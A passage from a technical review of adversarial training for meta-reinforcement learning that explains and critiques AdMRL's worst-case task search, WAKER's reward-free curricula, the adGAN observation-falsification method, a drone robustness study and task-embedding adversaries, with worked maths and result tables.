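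Because the discriminator does not use rewards, it detects that the agent's behaviour changed but not whether the change was an improvement. A task would get a high score if the gradient step helped the agent a great deal, and a low score if the step did nothing, however poor the agent's return. Mehta and colleagues wanted the particles to find cases of negative adaptation, where the gradient step makes the agent worse. On the humanoid, the weaker policies often got worse after the step, and Meta-ADR did not help with this.

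The benefits were uneven elsewhere too. On the plane, MAML with Meta-ADR generalised much better inside and outside the training square. With the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Meta-ADR made no visible difference to reaching a position and an insignificant difference to running at a given speed. The humanoid's results became somewhat steadier.

### What AdMRL carries from task to task

Lin and colleagues address the same sensitivity, but they drop the task distribution and optimize performance on the worst task in the family. MAML carries starting parameters for a policy from one task to the next, while their method, AdMRL, carries a model of the dynamics, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. All tasks in the family have the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards, so one model works for all of them.

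When a new task arrives, the agent receives the task's parameters $\psi$, which determine the reward formula. It then trains a new policy inside the model, without taking a step in the real environment. Lin and colleagues call this zero-shot adaptation. The "real" environment here is the simulator that the model imitates, and none of these experiments used a physical robot. If there is time, the agent can then collect real experience and use it to improve both the model and the policy.

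With a perfect model and enough training, this policy would be optimal on every task. Its regret on a task therefore measures how much the model's errors reduce its reward on that task. For example, errors in predicting how the robot moves at high speed don't reduce the reward on a task where the robot must stand still.

Write $w$ for the weights of the model, $J(\theta,\psi)$ for the real return of policy $\theta$ on task $\psi$, and $\hat J_w(\theta,\psi)$ for the return that the model predicts. The adapted policy is the best one according to the model:

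$$\hat\theta(w,\psi) = \arg\max_\theta \hat J_w(\theta,\psi)$$

AdMRL looks for the model with the smallest regret on its worst task:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\psi\in\Psi} \; L(w,\psi), \qquad L(w,\psi) = \max_\theta J(\theta,\psi) - J\big(\hat\theta(w,\psi),\psi\big)$$

For a fixed task, lowering $L$ is ordinary model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent collects data on the task and refits the model. The new part is the search over $\psi$.

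### The gradient through the adapted policy

To move the task uphill, the algorithm needs the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\psi$. Let $\theta^*$ be the policy that is really the best on the current task. Then

$$\frac{dL}{d\psi} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi}\Big|_{\theta^*} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi}\Big|_{\hat\theta} - \left(\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\psi}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{\hat\theta}$$

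The first two terms describe how the two policies' returns would change if the reward formula changed but the policies' behavior did not. The algorithm estimates these terms by running each policy and differentiating the rewards it receives, so the reward formula must be differentiable.

The last term is there because changing the task also changes the adapted policy. The best policy, $\theta^*$, has no such term because it maximizes the real return, so a small change to it has no first-order effect on that return. The adapted policy maximizes the return under the model, but generally not the real return, so its term remains.

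This leaves $\partial\hat\theta/\partial\psi$, the effect of the task on the outcome of a long training run. Differentiating through every update of that run would be very slow. Lin and colleagues avoid it with the implicit function theorem, which needs only the condition that holds when training has finished:

$$\frac{\partial \hat J_w}{\partial\theta}\big(\hat\theta,\psi\big) = 0$$

If $\psi$ moves a little, $\hat\theta$ has to move so that this derivative stays at zero. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\hat J_w$ with respect to the policy parameters, and $M$ the matrix of mixed derivatives with respect to policy and task parameters. Differentiating the condition gives

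$$H\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\psi} + M = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\psi} = -H^{-1}M$$

The derivation assumes that each task has a single best policy in the model and that training has found it. A published review of Lin and colleagues' paper called this assumption probably invalid in most deep reinforcement learning. Different weights can produce the same behaviour in a neural network, and training usually stops near a peak instead of exactly on it. The formula is better seen as an approximation, and experiments have to show whether it is useful.

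### A worked example

A one-move problem shows how the search behaves. The agent starts at $s = 0$, chooses an action $a$ and ends at $s' = s + a$. Its reward is $-(s'-t)^2$, where the target $t$ is the task parameter and can be anywhere between −3 and 3. The agent's model wrongly predicts $s' = s + 0.8a$.

To reach the target according to the model, the agent chooses $a = t/0.8 = 1.25t$. It really lands at $1.25t$ and overshoots by $0.25t$. The best possible reward is 0, so the regret is

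$$L(t) = (0.25t)^2 = 0.0625\,t^2$$

The regret is 0.0625 at $t = 1$ and 0.5625 at $t = 3$. The model makes the same proportional error on every task, but its regret is nine times as large on the distant target.

The policy here has a single parameter, the action itself, so every term of the gradient is easy to check. The model predicts a return of $-(0.8\theta-t)^2$, which gives $H = -1.28$ and $M = 1.6$. The implicit function theorem then gives $\partial\hat\theta/\partial t = 1.6/1.28 = 1.25$, which agrees with the direct solution. At the adapted policy, $\partial J/\partial\theta = -0.5t$ and $\partial J/\partial t = 0.5t$. At the best policy, $\partial J/\partial t = 0$. Putting these together,

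$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 0 - 0.5t - 1.25\,(-0.5t) = 0.125t$$

This matches the derivative of $0.0625t^2$. Leaving out the last term would give $-0.5t$, and the search would move toward $t = 0$, the easiest task. The algorithm therefore can't treat the adapted policy as fixed while it changes the task.

With a step size of 4, each update multiplies the target by 1.5. If a step goes beyond the allowed range, the algorithm moves the target back to the nearest permitted value:

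| Update | Target | Agent's action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.25 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.813 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 3 (3.375 before the correction) | 3.75 | 0.5625 |

A search that started at a negative target would end at −3, and one that started exactly at 0 would not move, because the gradient there is zero. If regret has several peaks across a task family, gradient ascent can stop at one that is not the highest.

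In this example, the agent could learn from a single real move on any task except $t = 0$ that the true coefficient is 1, and the corrected model would work for every target. But a robot's dynamics may differ between walking and sprinting in ways that can't be learned from walking data. If so, it matters which tasks the agent practises.

### The training loop

For a neural network, $H$ is too large to invert. A policy with 5,000 parameters would have a matrix of 25 million entries. Lin and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method, which solves $Hx = b$ by multiplying $H$ by a series of vectors and never writes out the matrix. Each product costs about as much as evaluating the policy's objective, up to a constant factor. The method needs a positive definite matrix to converge reliably, and in their experiments the matrix never was, so they solve the equivalent system

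$$H^\top H x = H^\top b$$

whose matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues. They run 200 iterations of this. The number of such systems equals the number of task parameters, two or three for most of their families, so the search adds little computation to the rest of training.

The products are estimated from sampled trajectories, so they can be noisy. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (Shi, Shishika and Wang, 2026) uses the same implicit-function formula to adjust a policy when an opponent's behaviour changes. In a pursuit game on a six-by-six grid, small enough to calculate the exact derivatives, a trajectory-based estimator of this kind needed many complete episodes to become accurate. AdMRL samples the trajectories for $H$ and $M$ inside its model, which uses computation but no real experience. Lin and colleagues judge the gradient by the tasks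 it leads to and do not check it against an exact value.

The full algorithm repeats the following steps for each training task:

1. It starts a new policy at random and trains it inside the current model on the current task. This gives the adapted policy $\hat\theta$.
2. It collects real experience on the task, refits the model to all the data so far, and improves the policy inside the model. After three rounds of this, it treats the result as the best policy $\theta^*$.
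3. It uses the two policies to estimate the gradient of the regret.
4. It moves the task parameters one step along this gradient and corrects them if they have left the allowed range.

On the first task, the model has no data yet, so the algorithm skips the zero-shot policy, collects more experience than usual, and then picks the second task at random.

In step 2, AdMRL estimates the best possible return on a task using a reference policy, which is the agent's own policy after more practice on that task. PAIRED uses its antagonist for the same purpose. One reviewer understood AdMRL to need an oracle for the best possible return, but it needs only this estimate. The adversary takes one gradient step per training task, so it never finishes its search, and the search chooses at most 18 of the 20 tasks. AdMRL therefore trains on increasingly hard tasks, whereas the min-max objective would require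 training on the worst task for each successive model.

### Tasks and training budgets

Lin and colleagues tested AdMRL on simulated robots in five families of tasks. In four of them, the agent has to match a target velocity, and in three of those four it also has to match a target height. In the fifth, the reward is a weighted sum of the robot's 18 state variables, and the task parameters are the weights.

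| Robot | Task parameters | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Forward velocity; height | −2 to 2; 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Walker | Forward velocity; height | −2 to 2; 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Ant | Velocity in two directions | −3 to 3 each |
| Ant | Velocity in two directions; height | −3 to 3 each; 0.4 to 0.6 |
| HalfCheetah | A weight for each of 18 state variables | −1 to 1 each |

The HalfCheetah family is less arbitrary than it sounds. Different weights led the robot to jump, flip forwards or flip backwards.

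AdMRL used far less real experience in training than the two meta-RL methods in the comparison:

| Method | Training tasks | Real samples |
|---|---|---|
| AdMRL | 10 or 20 | 0.4 or 0.8 million |
| PEARL | 150 | 2.5 million |
| MAML | 150 | 80 million |

Much of this saving comes from training the agent in the model instead of the real environment. With Lin and colleagues' settings, each task after the first takes about 20 million steps in the model, so a run of 20 tasks takes more than 400 million. This is worthwhile when real experience is slow or dangerous to collect, but not when the environment is already a fast simulator.

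AdMRL had higher average returns on the test tasks than MAML and PEARL in every task family. It was ahead even before collecting any experience on the test task, and further experience often changed its returns very little. These results are averages over three random seeds.

### Separating the adversary from the model

The comparison with MAML and PEARL cannot show that the adversary helped, because AdMRL has two other advantages. It receives the reward formula, whereas MAML and PEARL have to infer the task from rewards, and it has a dynamics model to train in, which they lack. Either advantage alone could have let AdMRL beat them, even with tasks chosen at random.

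This objection dominated the review of the paper. One reviewer considered the comparison irrelevant and asked for a multi-task policy that also receives the task parameters. Lin and colleagues added three such baselines: a policy trained jointly on all tasks, and versions of MAML and PEARL that take the parameters as input. AdMRL beat all three, using about a hundredth of the training data of the first two and a third of PEARL's. They suggest that the best policy may depend on the task in too complicated a way for one network to express.

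Two reviewers remained puzzled because they had expected a policy with the same information and much more data to do about as well, and one wanted to check that the new baselines were well tuned. According to the meta-review, the programme committee accepted Lin and colleagues' paper partly because of the added baselines. Those baselines do not settle the first reviewer's other point, that the tasks may require very little adaptation if a policy with no experience of a task already does almost as well as one with experience of it.

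A better test of the adversary compares AdMRL with two versions that choose tasks at random, one uniformly from the allowed range and the other from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Both keep the dynamics model, the reward formula and the number of training tasks (20), so any difference in performance between them and AdMRL should come from the choice of tasks.

On a six-by-six grid of test tasks, both random versions did well in the centre and worse towards the edges. After the same amount of practice on the test tasks, AdMRL had much lower regret at the edges and lower regret on its worst task. It also clearly did better on the HalfCheetah. Lin and colleagues show these results as heatmaps and curves, which don't give the exact size of the gain.

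The uniform version is more informative than the Gaussian one. For the Ant with two velocities, about 11 of 20 training tasks drawn uniformly have at least one velocity above 2 in magnitude. Only about two of 20 do when drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, so the Gaussian version's weakness at the edges is expected.

Plots of the training tasks show that AdMRL soon moved to the edges of the range. Someone who guessed that extreme tasks are the hardest could sample only from the edges, without a gradient, a matrix or a second policy. Neither baseline tests this simpler rule, so the experiments show that concentrating on the edges helps, but not how much the regret gradient adds beyond that.

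The HalfCheetah family gives some indirect evidence that the gradient helps. Its rewards are proportional to the weights, so doubling every weight doubles the regret without changing the best behaviour. This scaling alone puts the worst task on the edge of the 18-dimensional box of weights. Every behaviour that is best for a task on the edge is also best for some task inside, so random draws from the interior can in principle cover every kind of behaviour. If AdMRL does better here, it has probably found combinations of weights on which the model does badly, which a person could hardly guess in 18 dimensions. The test is weak, though, because the "worst case" is only the worst of 20 random tasks on the edge of the box.

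Lin and colleagues also tested generalisation by training on Ant velocities between −3 and 3 and testing on the boundary of a larger square, where velocities reach ±5. AdMRL again had much lower regret than both random versions, and its model predicted the robot's movements on these tasks more accurately. The more accurate predictions support the method's premise that hard tasks supply the data the model lacks. However, the test favours AdMRL, because the adversary had already moved training to the edge of the training range, nearest the test tasks.

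### What a person has to know in advance

For AdMRL, a person writes the reward formula, chooses its parameters and sets their range. The range matters a great deal if the search ends at its edge, because whoever sets the limit then decides which tasks the agent will practise most. In the worked example, raising the limit on the target from 3 to 6 would move the worst task to 6 and raise the worst regret from 0.5625 to 2.25.

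The reward formula has a similar influence, because regret is on the same scale as the reward. On the three-parameter Ant, an error in height counts 30 times as much as an equal error in velocity. Lin and colleagues chose the weights so that each part would contribute about equally to the reward. With other weights, the adversary might have searched for a different weakness. They also tried six step sizes for the task search and chose a different one for almost every robot, from 2 on the Hopper to 16 on the HalfCheetah.

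Lin and colleagues defend assuming a known family of tasks by arguing that a worst case is hard to define without one and that hand-written families of reward functions are reasonable in real applications. For future work, they propose an intermediate case in which the family is available during training but the agent has to infer the test task's parameters from experience. That would bring AdMRL closer to standard meta-RL.

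AdMRL assumes that the physics stays the same and only the goal changes, whereas RARL's robots had to cope with changes in mass and friction. One reviewer noted that this restriction limits AdMRL's use for broader kinds of transfer.

Unlike AdMRL, Meta-ADR needs no formula for the rewards, only the range of task parameters, and it can work with tasks that differ in their physics. However, it measures a task's difficulty only indirectly. No one has compared the two methods directly, and their experiments differ in the learner, the tasks and the measure of success, so AdMRL's stronger results do not establish that its way of choosing tasks is better.

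### Searching for model errors without a reward

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) removes the need for a reward formula during training. Its method, WAKER, trains a dynamics model across environments with different physical layouts, for use with rewards specified later. The objective resembles AdMRL's, except that the worst case is over every environment and every possible reward.

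Such a search sounds hopeless, but regret in this setting comes from model errors, and an algorithm can look for those directly. In the worked example, the prediction is wrong by $0.2a$, so the largest allowed action exposes the largest error, with no mention of a target. Rigter and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the regret on any task is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

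Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's average prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, under a policy that seeks out its errors. The bound is loose, so it serves more as motivation for the method than as a guarantee of the result. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600 while no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the error is below about 0.0025.

In practice, WAKER trains several models and takes their disagreement as an estimate of the error. It collects most of its data in the environments where they disagree most, and the rest in random ones. Rigter and colleagues compared it with random environments and with two schedules based on expert knowledge. One expert schedule used only the single most complex environment, and the other favoured complex environments but kept some variety. The table gives the average over the worst tenth of 100 test environments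 for three of the tasks, with five seeds:

| Task | Random environments | WAKER | Mostly complex | Only the most complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot sorting blocks | 0.397 | 0.711 | 0.482 | 0.240 |
| Car robot sorting blocks | 0.665 | 0.894 | 0.624 | 0.041 |
| Robot walking on rough ground | 749 | 818 | 792 | 543 |

Practising only in the most complex environment was worse than choosing at random on all three, so an adversary that went straight to the hardest case and stayed there could do harm. AdMRL may avoid this because it moves through a series of tasks and refits its model to the data from all of them. The "mostly complex" schedule came close to WAKER on rough ground but fell well behind it on the sorting tasks. A person's guess about difficulty can be good enough in one family and poor in another, so it is hard to predict how the missing edge-only baseline for AdMRL would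 have performed.

There appear to be no independent tests of AdMRL. WAKER was not a test of AdMRL itself, and Shi and colleagues cite AdMRL only as background. Later work on adversarial task selection has also used a different approach. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) trains an adversary to generate whole distributions of tasks, with a limit on how far the distributions may shift.

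## 2021: generated false observations during meta-training

AdMRL makes the agent's tasks harder, but the agent always receives a correct reading of its state. Real sensors drift and pick up noise, and attackers can tamper with them. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chen and Wang, 2021) trained MAML while a second network falsified the agent's observations at every step. The paper calls this network adGAN and the resulting agent adMRL. Because adMRL is easy to confuse with the unrelated AdMRL, "the adGAN method" is a clearer name.

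The rewards remain correct, unlike in later work on corrupted rewards. Suppose an agent has to move a point to a goal 0.5 to the right of its start, and the reward at each step is the negative distance to the goal. If the sensor reads 0.2 too far to the right, the agent stops the point at 0.3, where the reading is 0.5. It then receives a reward of -0.2 at every step, or -20 over 100 steps.

An agent that adapts has some protection against a constant sensor error, because the error is much the same as a different goal. The agent's first batch of experience can show that the reward is highest where the sensor reads 0.7, and a gradient step can then move the agent towards that reading. An effective attack therefore has to vary its errors from state to state.

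### How the generator learns

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. GANs are usually used to imitate real data, for example to produce realistic pictures of faces. Xiao and colleagues had already used GANs to attack image classifiers, and Chen and colleagues adapted this approach to reinforcement learning.

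Their generator $G$ takes the true state $x$ and outputs a change $G(x)$, so the agent observes $x + G(x)$. Three losses determine what changes it learns to make. The first comes from the discriminator $D$, which outputs a number near 1 for states that it takes to be real:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator tries to raise this number and the generator tries to lower it, which it does by making altered states that pass as real. The second loss penalises changes longer than a limit $c$:

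$$L_{\text{size}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; \lVert G(x)\rVert - c\big)\big]$$

The third is the return of the adapted agent on altered observations, $\tilde J(\phi_i)$. The generator minimises the weighted sum

$$\tilde J(\phi_i) + 0.8\,L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{size}}$$

with $c = 0.2$. Without the return, the generator could satisfy the other two losses by changing nothing, since a true state is perfectly realistic. The return gives it a reason to interfere.

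The size limit is soft. A change of length 0.5 exceeds it by 0.3 and adds a penalty of only 0.06. If the return enters the sum at its raw scale, lowering it by one point offsets the penalty for exceeding the limit by five units. The discriminator has little more influence, since raising its output on a false state from 0.1 to 0.5 improves the generator's objective by about 0.47. Chen and colleagues report a single set of weights for environments where returns range from about 50 to below −500, so unless their code rescales the returns, the balance between damage and plausibility must differ greatly between robots.

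The discriminator also judges each state separately, so it can miss a reading that looks normal by itself but is impossible given the previous one, for instance if the point appears to jump back and forth. A simple check on consecutive readings might catch such an attack.

Unlike RARL, the method does not require a person to choose points of contact for each robot. It still needs a hand-written family of tasks, the weights and the limit $c$. That limit applies to the whole state vector, so an error of 0.2 in a joint angle counts the same as an error of 0.2 in a velocity.

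### Two batches of false readings

The adGAN method falsifies the observations in both of MAML's batches of episodes, before and after the gradient step. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The starting policy $\theta$ plays some episodes of task $i$ on altered observations, and a gradient step on this experience gives the adapted policy $\phi_i$.
2. The adapted policy plays new episodes of the same task, again on altered observations.
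3. MAML moves the starting parameters in the direction that raises the adapted policies' returns.
4. The generator updates its weights to lower those same returns, while the discriminator learns from the true and altered states in both batches.

False observations in the first batch make it harder for the agent to adapt to the task, and those in the second make it harder to act on what it has learned. To save computation, Chen and colleagues calculate the generator's return loss from the second batch only. The generator therefore probably learns to mislead an agent that has already adapted, and gets little direct training in disrupting the adaptation itself. A generator trained specifically to falsify the first batch might do more harm, since one bad gradient step affects every later episode.

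Chen and colleagues do not explain an important step, which is how they compute the gradient of the return with respect to the generator. The return depends on the generator through the simulator, which an algorithm cannot normally differentiate. One solution would be to use the policy-gradient formula, where the altered state is an input to the policy network, and follow the gradient back through that network. Their pseudocode refers instead to an equation that only adds a change to an input. It also starts the attack in the first round, although they say that in their experiments they first trained the agent normally and used the attack only for fine-tuning.

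### One-step gradient attacks and random noise

Chen and colleagues compared the adGAN method with two simpler ways to falsify observations. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from research on image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning policies in 2017. It needs no trained generator. At each step, the attack calculates how the agent's loss would change with each number in the observation, then moves every number by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

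$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

If the gradient is 0.02 for the point's first coordinate and −3 for its second, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ adds 0.2 to the first and subtracts 0.2 from the second, although the first hardly matters. A generator can learn to put all of its permitted change into the second coordinate. The total length of an FGSM change also grows with the number of state variables. For 16 variables it is $0.2\sqrt{16} = 0.8$, four times adGAN's limit. Chen and colleagues suggest that changing every dimension by this fixed amount can make FGSM too strong for the agent to learn anything useful.

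The two attacks also differ in time horizon. FGSM uses the gradient at the current state and carries nothing over between steps. A generator trained on the return of whole episodes could learn to cause a small error that leads to a fall later.

Chen and colleagues generated random noise independently of the agent, adding a separate draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 to every number in the observation. In both the noise and FGSM versions, they first trained the agent on true observations because they found reinforcement learning too unstable otherwise. In the noise version, they began adding noise after 300 of the 500 training steps.

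The disturbances in these baselines differed in strength. On the plane, noise with standard deviation 1 moves the reading by 1.25 on average, about six times adGAN's limit. For a state with 16 numbers, the average is nearly 4, about 20 times the limit. Chen and colleagues write that they chose the best settings for all baselines, but they report only this one noise level. Their formula for the FGSM baseline also takes the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. That gradient would have the wrong number of entries to add to an observation, so the formula is probably a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about what the baseline did.

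### Returns under the generated attack

The table gives average returns on test tasks while adGAN falsifies the observations. Higher is better, so −47.7 beats −50.2.

| Environment | MAML | adGAN method | Random-noise training | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | −50.2 | −47.7 | −47.8 | −54.1 |
| HalfCheetah direction | 50.3 | 53.4 | 24.3 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | −30.8 | −30.2 | −30.9 | −31.4 |
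| Reacher | −561 | −483 | −516 | −572 |
| Ant | −18.7 | −17.8 | −18.4 | −22.1 |

The adGAN method has the highest return in every environment, which is some evidence of a real effect. But most of its gains over MAML are small. They are between 2 and 6 per cent in four environments, though the gain on Reacher, a simulated arm, is 14 per cent. In 2D navigation, the method beats random noise by 0.1. The results table doesn't report the number of training runs or the spread between them, so it is unclear whether a gap of 0.6 on HalfCheetah velocity exceeds the usual variation. MAML's results vary a great deal from run to run, as Mehta and colleagues found on a similar navigation task.

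On true observations in 2D navigation, MAML scored −12.18 and the adGAN method −12.50, so the extra training barely lowered performance. Random-noise training scored −13.37 and FGSM training −21.15. Under attack, MAML's score fell by 38.0 points and the adGAN method's by 35.2. The adGAN method therefore reduced the drop by about 7 per cent, but its score under attack was still roughly four times as bad as its score on true observations.

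Training with a badly chosen attack can be worse than no adversarial training. On HalfCheetah direction, where the robot has to run forwards or backwards, MAML scored 50.3 without adversarial training. Training with random noise halved that return, and training with FGSM reduced it to almost nothing. Both disturbances were probably too strong to learn from. This supports the idea of an attack that adjusts to the agent, but FGSM or noise with a smaller $\varepsilon$ or standard deviation might have worked as well.

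Chen and colleagues also tested the agents against random noise at three levels, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They report that the adGAN method always did better than MAML, while FGSM training gave the highest returns in 2D navigation. This test is useful because the adGAN agent had trained against a different kind of disturbance. However, the results appear only as curves, and Chen and colleagues found that random noise reduced returns less than their generated attack did.

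### Why a fresh attacker would be a stronger test

The main test attacks the agent with the same kind of generator it trained against. If the generator learned to shift the point's reading to the right, for example, the agent could learn to correct for shifts to the right, and a test with that generator would not show how the agent handles shifts to the left.

Chen and colleagues do not state whether all four agents faced one shared generator or each faced its own. A shared generator that had trained alongside the adGAN agent could bias the comparison in either direction. The adGAN agent would benefit from having practiced against it. But the generator would also have been trained to exploit that agent's weaknesses, so its attacks might work less well on MAML.

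A better test, like the one Pinto and colleagues used for RARL, would freeze each agent and train a new generator against it. All four agents would face the same size limit and the same amount of generator training. Researchers could repeat this from several random starting points and report the most damaging result for each agent. A frozen agent is an easier target than a learning one because weaknesses the attacker finds early remain. For a meta-RL agent, the attacker should also optimise its interference during the adaptation episodes, since falsified experience there could send the gradient step in the wrong direction. If the adGAN agent kept its lead under these conditions, researchers could conclude that it had become harder to attack in general.

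### A GAN-and-MAML baseline for drones

No one seems to have independently replicated the adGAN method, but a later study of drones used a closely related method as a baseline. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, simulated a drone that flies to a fixed destination past moving obstacles. The drone observes the relative positions of its destination and the nearest obstacle, along with the obstacle's velocity. It gets its own position from satellite navigation, and drones share their positions through broadcasts that are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so false observations are a realistic threat.

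Their own method increases the strength of the attack gradually. It starts from a policy trained with an adversary that controlled a tenth of each action. This policy's critic, a network that predicts returns, becomes the first "expert". Training then continues on false observations, with the maximum change to each number rising in steps of 0.25. At each stage, the method compares the current critic's prediction errors with the expert's and adjusts the critic to keep the two distributions close. The adjusted critic becomes the expert for the next stage.

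The measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of numbers of the same size, it can be calculated by sorting both and averaging the differences between matching entries. If the expert's errors are 0, 1 and 2 and the current critic's are 1, 1 and 4, the differences are 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1. Panda and colleagues call the result "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's word for things that gain from stress. Their formal definition is weaker, requiring only that the distance from the original critic's errors change little between stages and stay below that of a policy that does not adapt.

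In a later version of their study, Panda and colleagues describe the GAN-and-MAML baseline in more detail. A GAN produces false observations that lower the return predicted by the critic, and MAML trains the drone to adapt. The tasks are five attack strengths from 0 to 5, whereas Chen and colleagues' tasks were different goals, directions and speeds. Panda and colleagues credit the design to a 2021 paper by Wang, Li and Chan on learning rewards from demonstrations. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about the general idea than about the adGAN method.

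For the main test they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps and keeps the total change within a limit. With 50 steps, it can find more harmful changes than a single large step. They had scaled the observations to a standard deviation of 1, so a strength of 4 lets the attack move each number by up to four standard deviations. A second test simulated GPS spoofing by adding a position error of 0.05 units at every step. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of returns with eight obstacles under PGD and under spoofing.

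| Training | PGD, strength 4 | PGD, strength 5 | GPS spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG (standard training, no adversary) | −52.9 ± 12.4 | −50.6 ± 9.4 | −71.2 ± 8.3 |
| NR-MDP (adversary alters each action) | −89.0 ± 51.0 | −73.2 ± 20.2 | −307.1 ± 51.3 |
| PR-MDP (adversary sometimes takes over) | −74.3 ± 23.1 | −72.5 ± 22.4 | −248.0 ± 39.3 |
| SA-MDP (penalty for reacting to small observation changes) | −55.7 ± 14.4 | −54.4 ± 13.0 | −363.1 ± 55.1 |
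| GAN and MAML | −59.0 ± 10.2 | −59.9 ± 12.2 | −327.8 ± 60.3 |
| Gradual curriculum | −49.4 ± 10.7 | −47.8 ± 8.9 | −60.1 ± 11.4 |

The GAN-and-MAML agent did worse than standard training under all three attacks, and far worse under spoofing. But so did every other robust baseline. Either these methods all harm a drone's robustness, or they were poorly suited to this environment even without an attack. Returns without an attack would help distinguish the two explanations, but the table doesn't include them. The GAN-and-MAML agent also had only 100 meta-training episodes, which seems very few for a method that has to train a policy and a generator together.

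The curriculum's lead over standard training is about 3 points under PGD, well within the standard deviations, and 11 points under spoofing. The spoofing result is more interesting because the curriculum used only gradient attacks, so it suggests some resistance to a kind of attack that was absent from training. However, a constant position error is not adapted to the agent's weaknesses, so this test cannot replace one against a new attacker that targets them. In the later version, Panda and colleagues list independently trained seeds as future work, which suggests that the standard deviations mainly reflect variation between test flights.

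Some of their conclusions also conflict with their numbers. They write that the GAN-and-MAML agent slightly outperformed SA-MDP under PGD, and that both coped better with spoofing than NR-MDP and PR-MDP. The table shows the opposite in each case. The return also reflects route efficiency as well as safety. They observe that the GAN-and-MAML and SA-MDP agents had fewer conflicts with obstacles but lost reward by taking inefficient routes.

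### Imitating traffic or looking for failures

A generator can produce training data for a meta-RL agent without being an adversary. In *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) tested MetaLight, a 2020 method that uses meta-learning to prepare traffic-light controllers for new junctions and traffic patterns. The test traffic differed increasingly from the training traffic. MetaLight did reasonably well under some conditions, but its errors reached 22 per cent under others.

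GeneraLight extends MetaLight by training it on a wider range of simulated traffic. Taschin and colleagues describe the aim as realistic variety, which does not require knowing where the controller fails. They think GeneraLight improves adaptation, but they left it out of their tests because it adds complexity and does not change how MetaLight works.

At a junction where most cars travel north to south, a generator that imitates the traffic records will mostly produce more north-south traffic. According to Taschin and colleagues, a controller trained on such traffic would do worse at a junction where east-west traffic dominates. An adversary rewarded for long queues could learn to generate east-west surges, even if they were rare or absent in the records. It might also generate traffic that no city would ever see, so it needs a limit that keeps its output plausible. In the adGAN method, the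 discriminator and the size penalty provide that limit for observations.

Training on false observations would not prepare the controller for every such change. Taschin and colleagues point out that the same queue lengths can lead to different traffic over the next few minutes, for example when the arrival rate has changed. The controller then observes the queues correctly, but what it has learned about how traffic develops from them is wrong. To prepare for this, it needs to train on traffic that develops differently.

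## 2022 to 2023: an adversary inside the agent's task representation

The adversaries described so far interfere with something outside the agent, such as a robot's body, a maze, a reward formula or a sensor reading. In *Rethinking Learning Dynamics in RL using Adversarial Networks*, by Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), the adversary attacks the agent's task embedding, the internal vector that the agent makes from each task's label. They presented the method, ATE-PPO, at a NeurIPS workshop on deep reinforcement learning. The work also exists under the title *Boosting Exploration in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Networks*.

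### How TE-PPO turns a label into a skill

ATE-PPO is an adversarial version of TE-PPO, which adds a task embedding to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The embedding method comes from *Learning Skill Embeddings for Transferable Robot Skills* by Hausman, Springenberg and colleagues, whose conference version was titled *Learning an Embedding Space for Transferable Robot Skills* (2018). Kumar and colleagues used the TE-PPO code from garage, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms.

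The method trains three networks. The encoder receives the task label $t$, a one-hot vector, and outputs a probability distribution (normal in ATE-PPO) from which the agent draws the embedding $z$. The policy receives the state and $z$, but not the label. The inference network estimates $z$ from a short stretch of the agent's behaviour, six steps long in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. *Simulator Predictive Control* (2018), which uses the same kind of embedding, draws one $z$ per episode and uses it at every step.

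Because the embedding is random, one task can have several solutions. Some values of $z$ might send a robot round the left side of an obstacle and others round the right. Maximising the return gives the agent no reason to keep both, so Hausman and colleagues add a bonus for the entropy of its actions on each task. This entropy is hard to calculate once the actions depend on $z$, but it can be split into three parts. Leaving out the state for brevity,

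$$H(a\mid t) = H(z\mid t) + H(a\mid z) - H(z\mid a,t)$$

The first part is the spread of the embeddings for the task, and the second is the randomness of the actions for a given embedding. The third is the uncertainty about $z$ that remains after someone has seen the actions. If $q$ is the probability that the inference network assigns to the true embedding, the average of $-\log q$ can never be smaller than this third part. Putting it in its place gives a lower bound on the entropy, which the agent can maximise along with its rewards. The full objective is

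$$\max\; \hat Q + \alpha_1 H(z\mid t)$$

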